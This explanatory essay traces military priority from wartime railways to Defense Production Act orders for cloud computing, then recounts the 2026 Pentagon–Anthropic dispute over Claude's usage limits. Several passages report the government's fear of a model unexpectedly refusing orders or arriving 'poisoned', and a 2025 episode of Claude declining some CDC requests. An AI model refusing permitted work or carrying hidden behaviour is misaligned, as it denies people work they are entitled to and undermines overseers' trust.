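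Across the country, the average freight car travelled 25.3 miles a day in January 1917 and 18.3 in January 1918, according to Dixon. This 28 percent fall had the same effect as losing more than a quarter of the cars. Some of the fall was due to the weather, as that winter was among the coldest on record in the East. But Dixon reports that there was no congestion west of Chicago.

Troops again moved well. By December the railroads had carried nearly 1.9 million soldiers, with little disturbance to ordinary passenger trains.

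On 6 January 1918, 213 steamers lay idle in New York harbor for lack of coal or cargo, while the Allies were desperately short of ships. Eleven days later Garfield ordered factories east of the Mississippi to close for five days and then on a series of Mondays, so that fewer goods would compete with coal for space on the railways. Many of those factories had war contracts. By then crowds had raided coal cars, schools had shut, and a man in Detroit had frozen to death in an unheated house.

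Johnson blames the administration for much of this, both for the tangle of priorities and for forcing down the price of coal the previous summer, which he thinks discouraged mining. Dixon puts more weight on the antitrust laws. Either could be right about why coal was scarce and the lines were slow to cooperate, but neither account explains why officials kept sending marked freight to ports that could not unload it.

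### Rules for workable priority

The same remedies kept appearing, usually after the damage was done, and the most obvious was to have one office decide which traffic went first. In 1862, when officers at the stations quarreled over troop trains, Haupt asked for the commander-in-chief to name someone to settle the order of the trains. In 1917 a *Memorandum Concerning Section 6*, written for the Wilson administration, proposed a single Transportation Priority Board. Germany's experience in 1870 shows the limits of this remedy. The order of 11 August restricted who could send supplies, but the sidings were still full in September. A single office can keep more wagons from being sent to crowded sidings, but someone still has to unload the wagons already there.

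Priority also has to be a ranking. An "urgent" tag puts a shipment ahead of unmarked freight but doesn't help a dispatcher choose between two urgent trains that need the same track. Someone has to rank shells, wheat and coal, and this takes more knowledge than it seems to, because some ordinary goods are needed to move the important ones. American officials ranked coal too low in December 1917 and found that warships' supplies and food for the Allies could not sail without it. The German army made much the same mistake with its factories. McAdoo put coal first as soon as he took charge of the railroads.

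The hardest rule to enforce was that no freight should leave until there was room for it at its destination. Under McAdoo, anyone expecting freight at the Atlantic ports had to obtain a permit before the railroad would supply a car. The applicant had to prove that he could take the goods away promptly, and the station agent could object if his yard was full. One committee, with a member from each railroad, reviewed all the applications, so a receiver who left cars standing on one line could not switch to another.

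By 1 October 1918 the waiting export freight had fallen from 44,320 carloads to 18,796, and monthly exports had risen from 683,000 tons in December 1917 to 1.52 million in September. Dividing the tonnage waiting by the tonnage exported each month gives a rough estimate of the typical wait, which fell from nearly three months in December, when about 2 million tons were waiting, to about two and a half weeks by the autumn, when about 850,000 were. The Railroad Administration was promoting its own work, its export figures leave out bulk grain and coal, and summer weather would have helped whoever ran the railways. Still, its ports handled more than twice the freight with fewer than half as many loads waiting, and warm weather alone had not produced that in 1917.

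The permits did not apply to the American government's war freight, which kept its priority. A joint committee chose the port for that freight, and experienced traffic managers in the army, the navy and other departments checked that their shipments did not conflict. The exemption was manageable because the committee and the managers still matched freight to available space.

American railroads can declare an embargo, refusing more freight for a place that cannot handle it. In 1916 Congress exempted government shipments from embargoes in peacetime, and section 11124 of Title 49 of the U.S. Code still contains a similar exemption. The exemption stops a railroad from holding up the army for its own convenience. But it also takes away the railroad's best means of preventing a jam when the freight comes from the government, which is the shipper most likely to cause one.

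Last, the people who run the trains should decide how to run them. The order of November 1862 established this in the Union army, and German field regulations later set the same rule. McAdoo gave his regional directors wide discretion, but they had to give up their posts with the companies because, as he wrote in his *Report to the President* (1918), "no man can serve two masters". One result was a decision to send fast through traffic by the northern lines and leave the tracks around Pittsburgh for the freight that began there, which no single company would have done for itself.

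That condition matters because operators are not always right about what is possible. Max Maria von Weber, a German railway engineer whom Pratt quotes, wrote in 1870 that armies had often demanded things no railway could do, and that railwaymen had often called things impossible "which were really not so". A company manager who wants to keep a good customer has a reason to call a military train impracticable. Prussia dealt with this by pairing the railwayman on each line commission with an officer.

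Military priority can work without making operators government employees. American railroads stayed in private hands in the Second World War and, according to Railway Age, carried more troops and supplies than in the First, with fewer cars and less congestion. The magazine's reviewer, who had spent 40 years in railroad public relations, gives private management much of the credit. But by then the army and the railroads also controlled when export freight left the factory, so that cars did not set out for a port that had no room for their loads.

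## Military priority on commercial computing

In September 1950, early in the Korean War, the United States passed a general law on military priority, the Defense Production Act. Priorities had failed in the Second World War because federal agencies gave a top rating to so many orders for steel, copper and aluminum in 1941 and 1942 that those orders alone exceeded the supply. Priority tags had overwhelmed the railroads in much the same way in 1917. From 1943 the War Production Board allotted fixed amounts of the three metals instead. Title I of the act lets the president use both methods, putting defense orders ahead of others or allocating materials, services and facilities directly.

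### How a rated order works

A rated order is a purchase order that the supplier must accept and fill before its ordinary business. The president has divided the power to issue these orders among several departments by type of goods. Commerce has the largest share, which covers industrial goods and services that no other department handles. Its rules are called the Defense Priorities and Allocations System. Commerce lets the Defense Department and a few other agencies rate their own orders for approved programs. The Defense Department has estimated that it places about 300,000 rated orders a year, so most are routine purchases.

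A rated order must show its rating, a delivery date, an authorized signature and a statement that the supplier has to follow the rules. The two ratings are DO and DX. DO orders go ahead of unrated orders, and DX orders go ahead of both. The secretary or deputy secretary of defense decides which military programs may use DX. If two orders with the same rating conflict, the supplier first fills the one with the earlier delivery date. If both are due on the same day, it starts with the one it received first.

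Suppliers must pass the rating on to their own suppliers. If a cloud provider needed extra network switches to fill a rated order, it would have to order them under the same rating, and the switch maker would have to put that order ahead of its other customers' orders.

A supplier has to reschedule other customers' work only as much as needed to meet the delivery date. It has 15 working days to accept or reject a DO order and 10 for a DX order. It may not charge the government more than it charges for comparable unrated orders. Willful violations can bring a fine of up to $10,000, a year in prison, or both.

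| Supplier's reason for refusing | Does it count? |
|---|---|
| Ordinary customers have already booked the capacity | No |
| An earlier order with an equal or higher rating needs it | Yes, but the supplier must offer the earliest date it can meet |
| It cannot meet the date even after moving ordinary customers | Yes, with the same duty to offer a date |
| The buyer will not accept its regular terms of sale or payment | Yes |
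| It does not supply the item or perform the service | Yes |
| It makes the item only for itself and has sold none for two years | Yes |

The act also protects a supplier from lawsuits by customers whose orders it delays for military work. Eastern Air Lines sued the aircraft maker McDonnell Douglas over jets that arrived about 80 days late on average, partly because production for the Vietnam War had come first. A jury awarded Eastern about $24.5 million. In 1976 an appeals court threw out the award and ordered a new trial. It held that the protection could cover a company that had obeyed informal government requests as well as formal orders. A cloud provider that displaced customers after a phone call from the Pentagon might therefore have a defense.

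The protection does not require the government to pay anyone. In 1996 the Supreme Court ruled against two companies that had made the herbicide Agent Orange under the act and wanted the government to repay what they had spent settling veterans' lawsuits. Displaced customers are in a worse position because they often have no contact with the government. In December 2020 Horizon Therapeutics announced a shortage of Tepezza, its drug for a thyroid-related eye disease. The contractor that filled its vials had to put Covid vaccines first, so patients had to wait until the following spring.

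### Whether the act is in force

On 5 December 2026 the Defense Production Act was in force, but most of it was due to expire on 11 December unless Congress renewed it. Congress has renewed it at least 53 times, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026). The act lapsed in October and November 2025. Congress then revived it until 30 January 2026, and the annual defense act extended it to 30 September, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2026). Congress next passed a stopgap spending law whose only change to the act was to move this date to 11 December. The president signed it on 2 September, according to GovConWire's *New CR Blocks New Defense Production Starts*.

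Another extension of the act looked likely. On 3 December the Senate majority leader took a procedural step toward combining a new stopgap with the annual defense bill (Rosenberg and Rainey (2026), *Lawmakers Eye Year-End Megabill to Avert Shutdown, Fund Military*). Senators expected the stopgap to last until February or March (Trapnell (2026), *December deadline to avoid US government shutdown looms*). Within the past 13 months, Congress had extended the act through both a stopgap and a defense bill.

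None of these extensions changed how priority works, but a House bill, H.R. 7688, would let the president use Title I only to address a declared national emergency, natural disaster or public health emergency. It would also extend the act to September 2031. The House Financial Services Committee approved the bill 41 to 0 in April, but by mid-August the Senate had no matching bill. An amendment offered to the House defense bill in June, printed in the House Rules Committee's *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33* (2026), would have extended the act to 2031 without changing the present powers.

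The emergency requirement may matter less than it appears to. Presidents keep dozens of declared national emergencies open, some for decades, and a government lawyer could probably connect a military need to one of them. The Defense Department would have more trouble meeting the requirement for its routine orders, many of which have nothing to do with an emergency.

The Congressional Research Service also notes that the president must find that a material is scarce and essential to defense, and that defense needs cannot otherwise be met without seriously disrupting the civilian market. The statute requires these findings only for controls on the general distribution of a material in the civilian market. A rated order for one data center's chips would not need them, but a plan to divide the country's chips among all users probably would.

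If the Defense Production Act lapsed, the president would lose most of Title I but keep some similar powers under older laws. President George H. W. Bush relied on those laws to put military orders first during the 1991 Gulf War, when the act had lapsed. One of them, part of the military draft law, still lets the president take over the plant of a supplier that refuses such an order. But these older laws cover articles, materials and products, so they could help an army buy chips but are a poor basis for demanding time on chips that someone else owns. Four of the act's own provisions never expire, including the protection from customers' claims and the power to sponsor voluntary agreements among competitors, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2025).

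### Chips and AI before 2026

During the 2021 chip shortage, car factories stopped for lack of parts, and some people urged President Joe Biden to use Title I to steer chips to carmakers, but he did not. The Commerce Department asked chipmakers and their customers for figures on stocks and orders, and Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo warned that she could compel them to answer. Most of the large companies complied.

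In October 2023, President Biden issued an executive order that used the Defense Production Act to require developers to report on the training, security and safety test results of any model trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. Owners of very large computing clusters had to report those clusters too. The order relied on the act's Title VII power to collect information from industry, so it gave the government no claim on anyone's chips. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, before the Commerce Department had finished the detailed reporting rule.

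Critics thought the order stretched a law about war production. In *The Defense Production Act*, an essay for the libertarian Cato Institute, Grabow (2026) argues more generally that presidents of both parties have turned a wartime law into an all-purpose tool for intervening in the economy. The complaint is stronger against the reporting duty than against a military order for computing, since the act's original purpose was to buy what an army needs.

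### Whether computing and models count

Rented computing capacity fits within the act fairly easily. The act's definition of "services" includes work needed for national defense programs, and its definition of "facilities" covers buildings and services relating to their use. Under Commerce's regulation, a rated order can cover services. A cloud provider already sells time on its chips to anyone who pays, so it could not claim that it doesn't offer the service.

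The regulation leaves out certain communications services that a separate executive order governs. If the government argued that a data center is a facility for wire communication, to use the emergency power in section 606, it would make it harder to send that data center a rated order.

Companies that do not rent out their chips have a better defense. An AI developer that trains models in its own data center and has never sold time there could rely on the exception for items a supplier makes only for itself. The army could still order access to the finished model, which the developer does sell. It could also ask the president to use the allocation power, a much larger step. Presidents have rarely used allocation since the Cold War, although the government used it in 2020 to keep masks and other protective equipment in the country.

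Lawyers disagree more about access to a model, and the Pentagon's threat in early 2026 to use the act against Anthropic made the question urgent. The easy case is an order that gives the military priority over other users for the same service every customer gets. In a chip shortage, the military would get faster answers and everyone else would wait longer.

A harder case is an order for the same model without the company's rules on how customers may use it. The government can argue that the act lets the president compel a company to accept an order, and that this power would have little effect if the supplier could rewrite the order. The company can reply that the rules are part of its regular terms of sale, which a buyer must accept. The regulation mentions terms of sale together with payment, which suggests prices, credit and delivery more than limits on use. But software licenses have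 long restricted use, and a court might well regard such restrictions as terms of sale.

The government's case is weakest if it wants the company to retrain the model. The company can object that it does not offer that service. The government can respond that the statute applies to any person the president finds "capable" of filling an order, which is a wider test than the regulation's, and that Commerce could amend its own regulation. The company could then argue that Congress never clearly authorized the president to order a company to create a new product, and that deciding what a model will and will not write is a form of speech. No court appears to have ruled on any of these arguments.

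### A rated order at a data center

Suppose, using invented figures, that a cloud provider has 100,000 AI chips at one site and rents them out at $2.50 per chip per hour. The Defense Department sends it a DO-rated order for 20,000 chips for 30 days. The order takes up 20,000 × 24 × 30 = 14.4 million chip-hours, for which the government pays $36 million.

| User | Chips before | Chips during the order | Chip-hours lost |
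|---|---|---|---|
| One AI developer's training run | 50,000 | 38,000 | 8.64 million |
| Online services that answer users' requests | 30,000 | 30,000 | 0 |
| Hospitals, universities and small firms | 10,000 | 10,000 | 0 |
| Customers on cheap, interruptible terms | 6,000 | 0 | 4.32 million |
| Spares to replace failed chips | 4,000 | 2,000 | 1.44 million |
| Defense Department | 0 | 20,000 | |

The provider first takes 6,000 chips from its interruptible customers. Cloud companies sell unused capacity at a steep discount on condition that they can take it back, often with only a couple of minutes' notice, so these customers have no grounds for complaint. The provider then gives up half its spares and takes the remaining 12,000 chips it needs from the training run.

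The developer's loss depends on whether the run can continue on fewer chips. If the order arrives on day 30 of a 60-day run, 36 million chip-hours of work remain. Over the next 30 days, the 38,000 chips still available complete 27.36 million chip-hours. The full 50,000 chips then finish the rest in 7.2 days. The developer gets its model about a week late and pays no more for computing than planned.

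Thousands of chips work in step during training, and engineers arrange the model across them in a particular pattern. Changing the pattern might take two days and leave 38,000 chips idle, at a cost of about $4.6 million. If the engineers cannot change it, the run stops for a month. The idle chips then cost $68.4 million, nearly twice what the government pays for the ones it took, unless the provider can rent them to someone else. A sudden stop would destroy little work because developers regularly save their progress. If they save every three hours, the average loss would be an hour and a half of work on 50,000 chips, or less than $200,000.

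The regulation does not tell the provider which unrated customer to displace. A hospital reading scans and a company generating advertisements rank equally, although the health department could issue rated orders to protect medical uses. Amazon, Microsoft and Google also build AI models, so they would have a reason to take chips from a rival developer before taking them from their own teams. The law protecting a supplier from damages would make such favoritism hard to challenge if the supplier could show that the order made some displacement necessary. The Defense Department could prevent this by asking the provider for its list of displaced customers before work began.

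A supplier has two weeks or more to reply, which is too long for computing. Under a DO order, a provider could take three weeks to answer a request for a month's use of its chips. Providers would probably answer faster in a war, but the rules come from industries where a month's delay was normal.

### What can move and what cannot

The displaced work in this example does not have to stop, because a computing job can move to another site without a vehicle. Over a 100-gigabit-per-second link, copying a trained model of 10 terabytes takes about 13 minutes, a petabyte (1,000 terabytes) takes about 22 hours, and ten petabytes take more than nine days. So a provider could move an online service to another region within an hour, but a research group with a very large image archive might find it quicker to wait.

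Chips also become available to the next user as soon as a job ends, whereas freight wagons had to travel back empty. But the army can still waste chips as it once wasted wagons, by taking them before it is ready. If its staff need six days to install software and get security approval, the 20,000 chips sit idle for a fifth of the month, which costs $7.2 million and deprives other customers of that capacity.

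Security rules limit how far the military can use ordinary data centers. The Defense Department sorts cloud work by sensitivity. Sensitive unclassified work may need machines that only government customers use, and secret work needs facilities cut off from the public internet, with cleared staff. A provider cannot quickly convert a commercial data center to meet these requirements. If the military's urgent job is secret, it cannot use the 20,000 chips in the example, even if it gives the order the highest priority rating.

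The chips that can run secret work already serve the government, so a rated order for them would mostly displace other agencies' work. A better plan might be to move less sensitive government work to commercial data centers and use the freed capacity for the urgent job. Railways did something similar when they sent slow freight by a secondary line to clear the main one for troops. Someone would have to know beforehand which government jobs can safely move.

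Location is another limit. Storage rules for military data make spare chips in Ireland or Singapore of little use to the Pentagon. Location also restricts displaced civilians. A European hospital may be unable to send patient records to the one region that has room, and a service that must respond in a fraction of a second cannot run on a different continent from its users.

Chips are also less interchangeable than railway wagons. Programs written for Nvidia's chips do not run directly on chips designed by Google or Amazon, and adapting a large system can take weeks. Training needs thousands of chips on one very fast network, so 2,000 available chips at each of ten sites cannot replace 20,000 in one building. The scattered chips would work nearly as well for running a finished model, since each request needs only a few chips. An army that mainly wants to run models can therefore accept scattered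 capacity, and should state this in its order, because that would displace far fewer other users.

### Paying for capacity in advance

Airlines have a different arrangement with the military, the Civil Reserve Air Fleet, set up in 1951 after the Berlin airlift. They promise aircraft and crews for emergencies, and in return they can compete for the Defense Department's peacetime passenger and cargo business. The military can call up aircraft in three stages, depending on the size of the emergency, and airlines have 24 to 48 hours to provide them. The airlines still fly and maintain their own planes and are paid for each flight.

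The military has activated the fleet three times, for the Gulf War of 1990–91, for the invasion of Iraq in 2003, and for the evacuation of Afghanistan in August 2021. In the Gulf War, civilian aircraft carried about two-thirds of the troops who went by air and about a quarter of the air cargo. In 2021 the military called up only 18 aircraft, from six airlines. These planes carried evacuees onward from bases outside Afghanistan so that military planes could keep flying into Kabul.

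The fleet differs from a rated order mainly in that airlines agree in advance to how many planes they may lose, so they can plan their schedules and insurance accordingly. Passengers have no say, but they can usually rebook. Cloud providers could go further and let customers choose whether to take on the risk of interruption. Customers who buy interruptible service already accept that they may lose their chips in exchange for a lower price.

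Keeping 20,000 of the invented provider's chips idle for the military all year would cost 20,000 × 8,760 hours × $2.50, or about $438 million. If the provider instead rented them to customers who accepted interruption for a 40 percent discount, and the government covered the discount, the cost would be about $175 million. The chips would stay in use, and customers who lost capacity in a crisis would have agreed to that risk in exchange for the discount. The government would also pay the normal price for any hours it used. It is uncertain whether enough large customers would accept these terms, and a developer in the last weeks of training an important model probably would not.

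Shipping offers a precedent for paying a retainer. Under the Maritime Security Program, the U.S. government pays the owners of up to 60 American-flagged merchant ships more than $5 million a year per ship for the right to use them in a war or emergency.

The nearest American proposal for computing comes from science. In March 2020 the White House, IBM and other organizations formed a consortium that gave Covid researchers free time on supercomputers and commercial clouds. The following year an interagency panel published a blueprint for a National Strategic Computing Reserve, in which companies, universities and national laboratories would agree in advance to provide machines and experts in an emergency. The blueprint dealt mostly with pandemics and natural disasters, and it seems never to have been carried out.

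A military version would need more preparation than the airlines do, because an ordinary data center cannot take secret work, whereas an ordinary airliner can carry soldiers with almost no changes. The government would have to pay providers to get security clearances for staff, build separate halls and test military software on their machines every few months. H.R. 7688 could help with planning because it would require agencies that use the act to report each year on their needs, including the results of a simulated crisis. It would also set up a subcommittee to study how AI, semiconductors and other new technologies affect defense.

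I expect the Defense Department would get more from such contracts than from rated orders, at least in the opening weeks of a war, when it has no time to prepare a new site. Rated orders would still be useful once the reserved capacity ran out.

### China's rules for mobilizing civilian resources

China's main law on this subject, the National Defense Mobilization Law of 2010, is broader than Title I. Once the state has ordered mobilization, it can requisition civilian resources if its own reserves are insufficient. The law defines civilian resources as the facilities, equipment, sites and other goods that organizations and individuals use for production, services and daily life. It does not mention computing, but a commercial data center fits the definition.

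Every organization and individual must accept a lawful requisition. The law exempts homes, household necessities and the essentials of welfare institutions such as orphanages. The state must return what it took after use, restore anything it altered, and compensate owners for direct economic losses under state rules. The arrangement therefore looks more like railway possession than a priority order. It depends on a formal mobilization, so the armed forces would need another way to get extra computing in peacetime or in a crisis short of war.

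China has more detailed rules for the military use of transport than of computing. Its National Defense Transportation Law, in force since 2017, covers railways, roads, ships and aircraft, including how builders and operators should prepare for military use. China has no equivalent law for computing.

Official policy on computing is mostly economic. In December 2023 the government published a plan for a national computing network that would link data centers, many of them in the west, where electricity is cheaper, with customers in the east. In 2025 the industry ministry published a plan for common standards so that users could find and rent capacity from different providers. The stated purposes are to use idle machines and lower costs, and neither plan is a mobilization plan.

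A working network of this kind would still give officials much of what a military planner needs, including a current list of machines and a way to send jobs to them. Prussian planners had to compile their list by hand, and American officials would have to get one from reluctant companies. But China's network would combine many makes of chip, and some cannot easily run software written for others. A law that lets the state requisition a data center does not solve that problem.

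## AI developers that set limits on military use

Railways carried whatever the army loaded onto them, and in Germany the law required them to. An AI developer writes its own terms of use and also trains the model, which influences which requests the model refuses. A government that overrules the terms may therefore find that the model still refuses some requests. In 2026 the US Defense Department, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, clashed with Anthropic over the company's limits on military use. The dispute reached two federal courts, and each side won in one of them.

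### Railway workers who refused

Railway companies argued with armies about money, wagons and delays, but rarely about whether a war was right. Their workers sometimes took sides. In September 1917 General Lavr Kornilov sent troops by rail toward Petrograd, then the Russian capital, to impose his own order on it. Railwaymen held up the trains, tore up track and sent units down the wrong lines, and the troops never reached the city. But the government supported the railwaymen, so they were resisting a rebellious general rather than the state.

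In May 1920, during the Irish War of Independence, Dublin dockers refused to unload munitions for British forces. Irish railwaymen joined them by refusing to run trains carrying munitions, armed soldiers or armed police. If soldiers boarded, the train stayed at the platform until they left. Britain governed Ireland and still controlled its railways under wartime arrangements, but this did not give it drivers willing to run these trains. The companies dismissed or suspended more than a thousand men, and the army sent much of its traffic by road and sea during the best months for military operations. The boycott ended in December, after the government threatened to withdraw its financial support and let the network close.

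France had dealt with strikers more quickly in 1910 by calling them up as soldiers. Either method works on people who decide each day whether to drive a train. An AI developer's engineers shape a model's behavior months before an officer uses it, and every copy has the same training, so dismissing the engineers afterward would not change the model.

### The contract and its two limits

Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (Northern District of California, 2026) sets out the undisputed facts of the dispute. American defense and intelligence agencies began using Claude, Anthropic's AI model, in 2024. The Defense Department gave the company a top secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting. From March 2025 the department used Claude Gov, models made for national security customers, through other companies' platforms. In July 2025 it signed a two-year agreement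 with Anthropic worth up to $200 million.

Anthropic trains its ordinary commercial models to follow human values and intentions, runs software that can detect and sometimes block harmful activity, and requires customers to accept a usage policy. The safeguards for Claude Gov were looser. Its monitoring software could not intervene, and it recorded risk scores that Anthropic could not see. Its usage policy allowed analysis of foreign intelligence and offensive cyber operations but always banned mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. Both bans were purely contractual, since Anthropic could not see how the military used the model and had no technical way to enforce them.

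In the fall of 2025 the Department wanted to put Claude on GenAI.mil, its internal AI platform. It asked Anthropic to remove every restriction and accept a clause allowing "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of the restrictions but kept the two bans. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that Claude was not yet reliable enough for autonomous warfare, given the harm a mistake could cause. He also argued that AI had made possible forms of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. For example, officials can lawfully collect scattered records about a person, and a model could assemble such records into profiles of millions of people.

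On 9 January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered that every contract for AI services include the "any lawful use" clause. Amodei and Emil Michael, the under secretary handling the talks, kept exchanging drafts by email. Amodei repeatedly offered to help the Department move to another supplier if it decided Anthropic was the wrong one.

### The ultimatum and the ban

Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns understandable, but said that other vendors had never raised them. He gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept all lawful uses. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk, a finding that a supplier endangers security, and bar it from working with the Department. He might instead use the Defense Production Act to force it to provide its services without the restrictions.

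Amodei publicly refused on 26 February. The next afternoon, more than an hour before the deadline, President Donald Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, giving agencies such as the Defense Department six months to phase it out. Hegseth then announced that he was directing the Department to designate the company a supply chain risk. He added that no contractor, supplier or partner of the US military could do any business with Anthropic, although he expected Anthropic to keep serving the Department for up to six months.

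The United States and Israel attacked Iran the following day, so the Department completed the formal paperwork during a war. Hegseth signed the determination on 3 March, and Anthropic received notice on 4 March. The Department then told its offices to remove the company's products within 180 days. Agencies including the Treasury, the State Department and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission had already begun to cut off access.

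### The Pentagon's argument about reliance

The Pentagon argued that an army could not safely build its systems on a product whose supplier claimed a say in how the army used it. In a memo dated 2 March, Michael wrote that terms stricter than the law gave Anthropic an operational veto. He later said that at a meeting on 4 December 2025, the company's leaders had said the Department would have to call them in real time to get an exception to either ban. Such a call would seriously handicap a commander with only minutes to act, even if the company always agreed.

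Michael also cited a conversation between an Anthropic executive and a software vendor in which the executive questioned Claude's use in a military operation. He took this as a sign that the company might interfere with uses its contract allowed. Amodei had told the Department that Anthropic did not object to that use, and the executive's concern is not described in the court record.

At a hearing in July, government lawyers also said that AI models were "so staggeringly enormous and opaque" that the Department could not evaluate them as it would a piece of hardware, according to ABC News' *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'* (2026). The government worried, as Lawfare summarized its position, that the company might build undisclosed guardrails into its products to enforce its own view of morality. Officers might then discover a restriction only when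 the model refused an order in combat. Unexpected refusals had occurred once, in 2025, when Claude declined some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the federal public health agency, which was using the commercial version. Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem.

The Department added that ending its own contract would not be enough, because Claude could still enter its systems through subcontractors. An exclusion order also covered subcontractors.

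The argument has force wherever an army depends on one model and cannot quickly replace it. But the government conceded that Anthropic's technology was no riskier than any other opaque AI model, so if the danger is opacity, it applies to every developer the Pentagon buys from.

### Anthropic's argument about retaliation

Anthropic argued that the government had punished it for its public statements. Its lawyers wrote in a brief quoted by MLex that Hegseth "did not uncover a plot to sabotage military systems". He had disagreed with the company's refusal to drop two narrow restrictions.

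The timing supported this argument. The restrictions had been in force for two years while the Department cleared the company for sensitive work, and nobody there had recorded a supply chain concern before March 2026. The threat came after newspapers reported the disagreement, and the ban came one day after Amodei's public refusal. In his announcement, Hegseth attacked the company's "arrogance" and "sanctimonious rhetoric". Even in a memo that was supposed to assess a security risk, Michael wrote that the risk had grown because Anthropic was behaving in an "increasingly hostile manner through the press".

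Anthropic also argued that a fear of sabotage in weapons systems would not explain the breadth of the measures, which required the housing finance regulator to stop using Claude and barred a company that sold boots to the army from using it for payroll. The 2025 agreement was worth at most $100 million a year, while Anthropic estimated that the full measures would cut its 2026 revenue by multiple billions of dollars, at least 20 times as much. Most of the threatened harm therefore lay outside the contract.

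Officials also kept dealing with Anthropic after calling it a danger. On 4 March, the day after the formal determination, Michael emailed Amodei about the latest draft contract, writing, "I think we are very close here." In April, White House officials discussed working with Anthropic on its new model, Mythos, and news reports said the National Security Agency (NSA) had begun to use the model.

Anthropic said it had no access to Claude and no "kill switch" once the Department had deployed it (Miller and Swift, 2026). A deployed model does not change. To update it, Anthropic has to train a replacement, which the Department and its cloud providers test before use. The government at first claimed that Anthropic could shut the model off during an operation, but later dropped that claim and argued that a future version might arrive "poisoned".

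Judge Lin also saw a contradiction in Hegseth's two threats, since using the Defense Production Act would have implied that the company was essential, while the designation implied that it was dangerous. Her objection is fair if the Department feared sabotage, because nobody would force a suspected saboteur to supply military software. But a military that fears depending on a supplier might reasonably consider either forcing it to keep supplying or dropping it. Anthropic's evidence is strongest against the bans that went beyond the Department's own systems. It is much weaker against a decision to stop buying Claude, which the company had offered to help carry out.

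### Two laws and two rulings

Hegseth had designated Anthropic under two laws, and Anthropic challenged each designation in a different court on 9 March. One law is section 3252 of Title 10 of the U.S. Code, on national security systems. The other is section 4713 of Title 41, part of the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, which sends legal challenges directly to the federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit (Anthropic 2026, appeal brief). The California case covered the section 3252 designation and the announcements of 27 February.

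| Measure | Law | Court | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trump's order that all agencies stop using Anthropic | None specified | Northern District of California, 27 August | Blocked |
| Hegseth's ban on contractors doing any business with Anthropic | None, as the government conceded | Northern District of California, 27 August | Struck down |
| Designation for national security systems | Section 3252 | Northern District of California, 27 August | Struck down |
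| Exclusion of Claude from the Department's supply chain | Section 4713 | D.C. Circuit, 25 September | Upheld, 2 to 1 |

Lin had provisionally blocked the first three measures on 26 March. In April the D.C. Circuit refused to do the same for the fourth, according to The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026). The judges did not want to manage the military's choice of AI suppliers during a war, and considered the financial harm to one company relatively contained.

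Lin's final ruling in August found that the government had violated the First Amendment by retaliating against protected speech, and the Fifth by giving Anthropic no chance to respond before it acted. She also found that the designation did not fit Section 3252, which concerns the risk that "an adversary" may sabotage or subvert a system. Lawfare traces the law to an attack in which a foreign intelligence service got into classified networks with a USB drive. Lin read it as applying to covert acts, and not to a supplier that openly insists on contract terms. The Department had also skipped required steps. It had not explained why milder measures would fail, and the risk assessment came from Michael, who was negotiating the contract at the time, although the rules assigned it to the under secretary for intelligence.

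She accepted some of Anthropic's arguments but rejected its claim, based on the Supreme Court's ruling against the 1952 steel seizure, that the president had exceeded his constitutional powers. She also noted that the Department was free to choose another AI vendor.

In September the D.C. Circuit decided in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026) that the Department could exclude Claude under the 2018 law. That law describes a risk that "any person" may manipulate a product, and does not require that person to be an adversary. Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, held that the Department had "ample support" for finding that continued use of Claude in its systems posed a security risk, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). Katsas wrote of the "deeply sobering prospect of overly constrained AI models shutting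 down unexpectedly" and causing operations to fail, as quoted in Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026).

Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, arguing that the law did not apply to a company that openly enforced limits it had disclosed, according to ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026).

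The outcomes are compatible. Read together, they allow the Pentagon to keep Claude out of its own information systems, including those that contractors supply or run. Other agencies may use Claude, and a defense contractor may use it for unrelated business. The August ruling was still in effect when the appeals court decided its case.

The two courts disagreed about why the government acted. Lin found that it had wanted to make an example of a critic. The D.C. Circuit found that the designation resulted from Anthropic's refusal to accept contract terms, not from its speech (Reason, *Anthropic's "Supply Chain Risk" Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree*, 2026). Part of the difference may come from the measures each court examined. Lin's case directly concerned the sweeping announcements of 27 February, which provide much of the evidence of retaliation, while the appeals court had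 to decide only on the exclusion from the Department's supply chain. But Lin also found retaliation in the narrower designation under section 3252, so the difference in scope does not fully explain the disagreement.

The majority's reasoning has another problem. A contractual ban cannot make a model shut down unexpectedly, and the record in California showed that Anthropic could not shut the model down either. Katsas's warning therefore applies to refusals that come from training. These are a real concern, but testing before deployment is meant to find them, and a model with no contractual limits could have them too.

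On 13 October Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. It argued that the ruling gives the defense secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors even without evidence of hostility or bad motive, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc* (Frazier, 2026) criticizes the majority for basing key parts of its ruling on a dictionary when Congress had explained which threats it had in mind. In November, while the case was still open, Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the full court would probably rehear it, citing three major cases since 2018 in which the court had reversed rulings that favored the executive.

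### What other developers accepted

OpenAI made its own agreement with the Pentagon hours after the government's announcements of 27 February. OpenAI said the military could use its models for all lawful purposes. It also said that the contract, by referring to existing laws and Pentagon policies, ruled out domestic mass surveillance and kept humans responsible for the use of force. Within days, after public criticism, the company announced more explicit wording on the surveillance of Americans.

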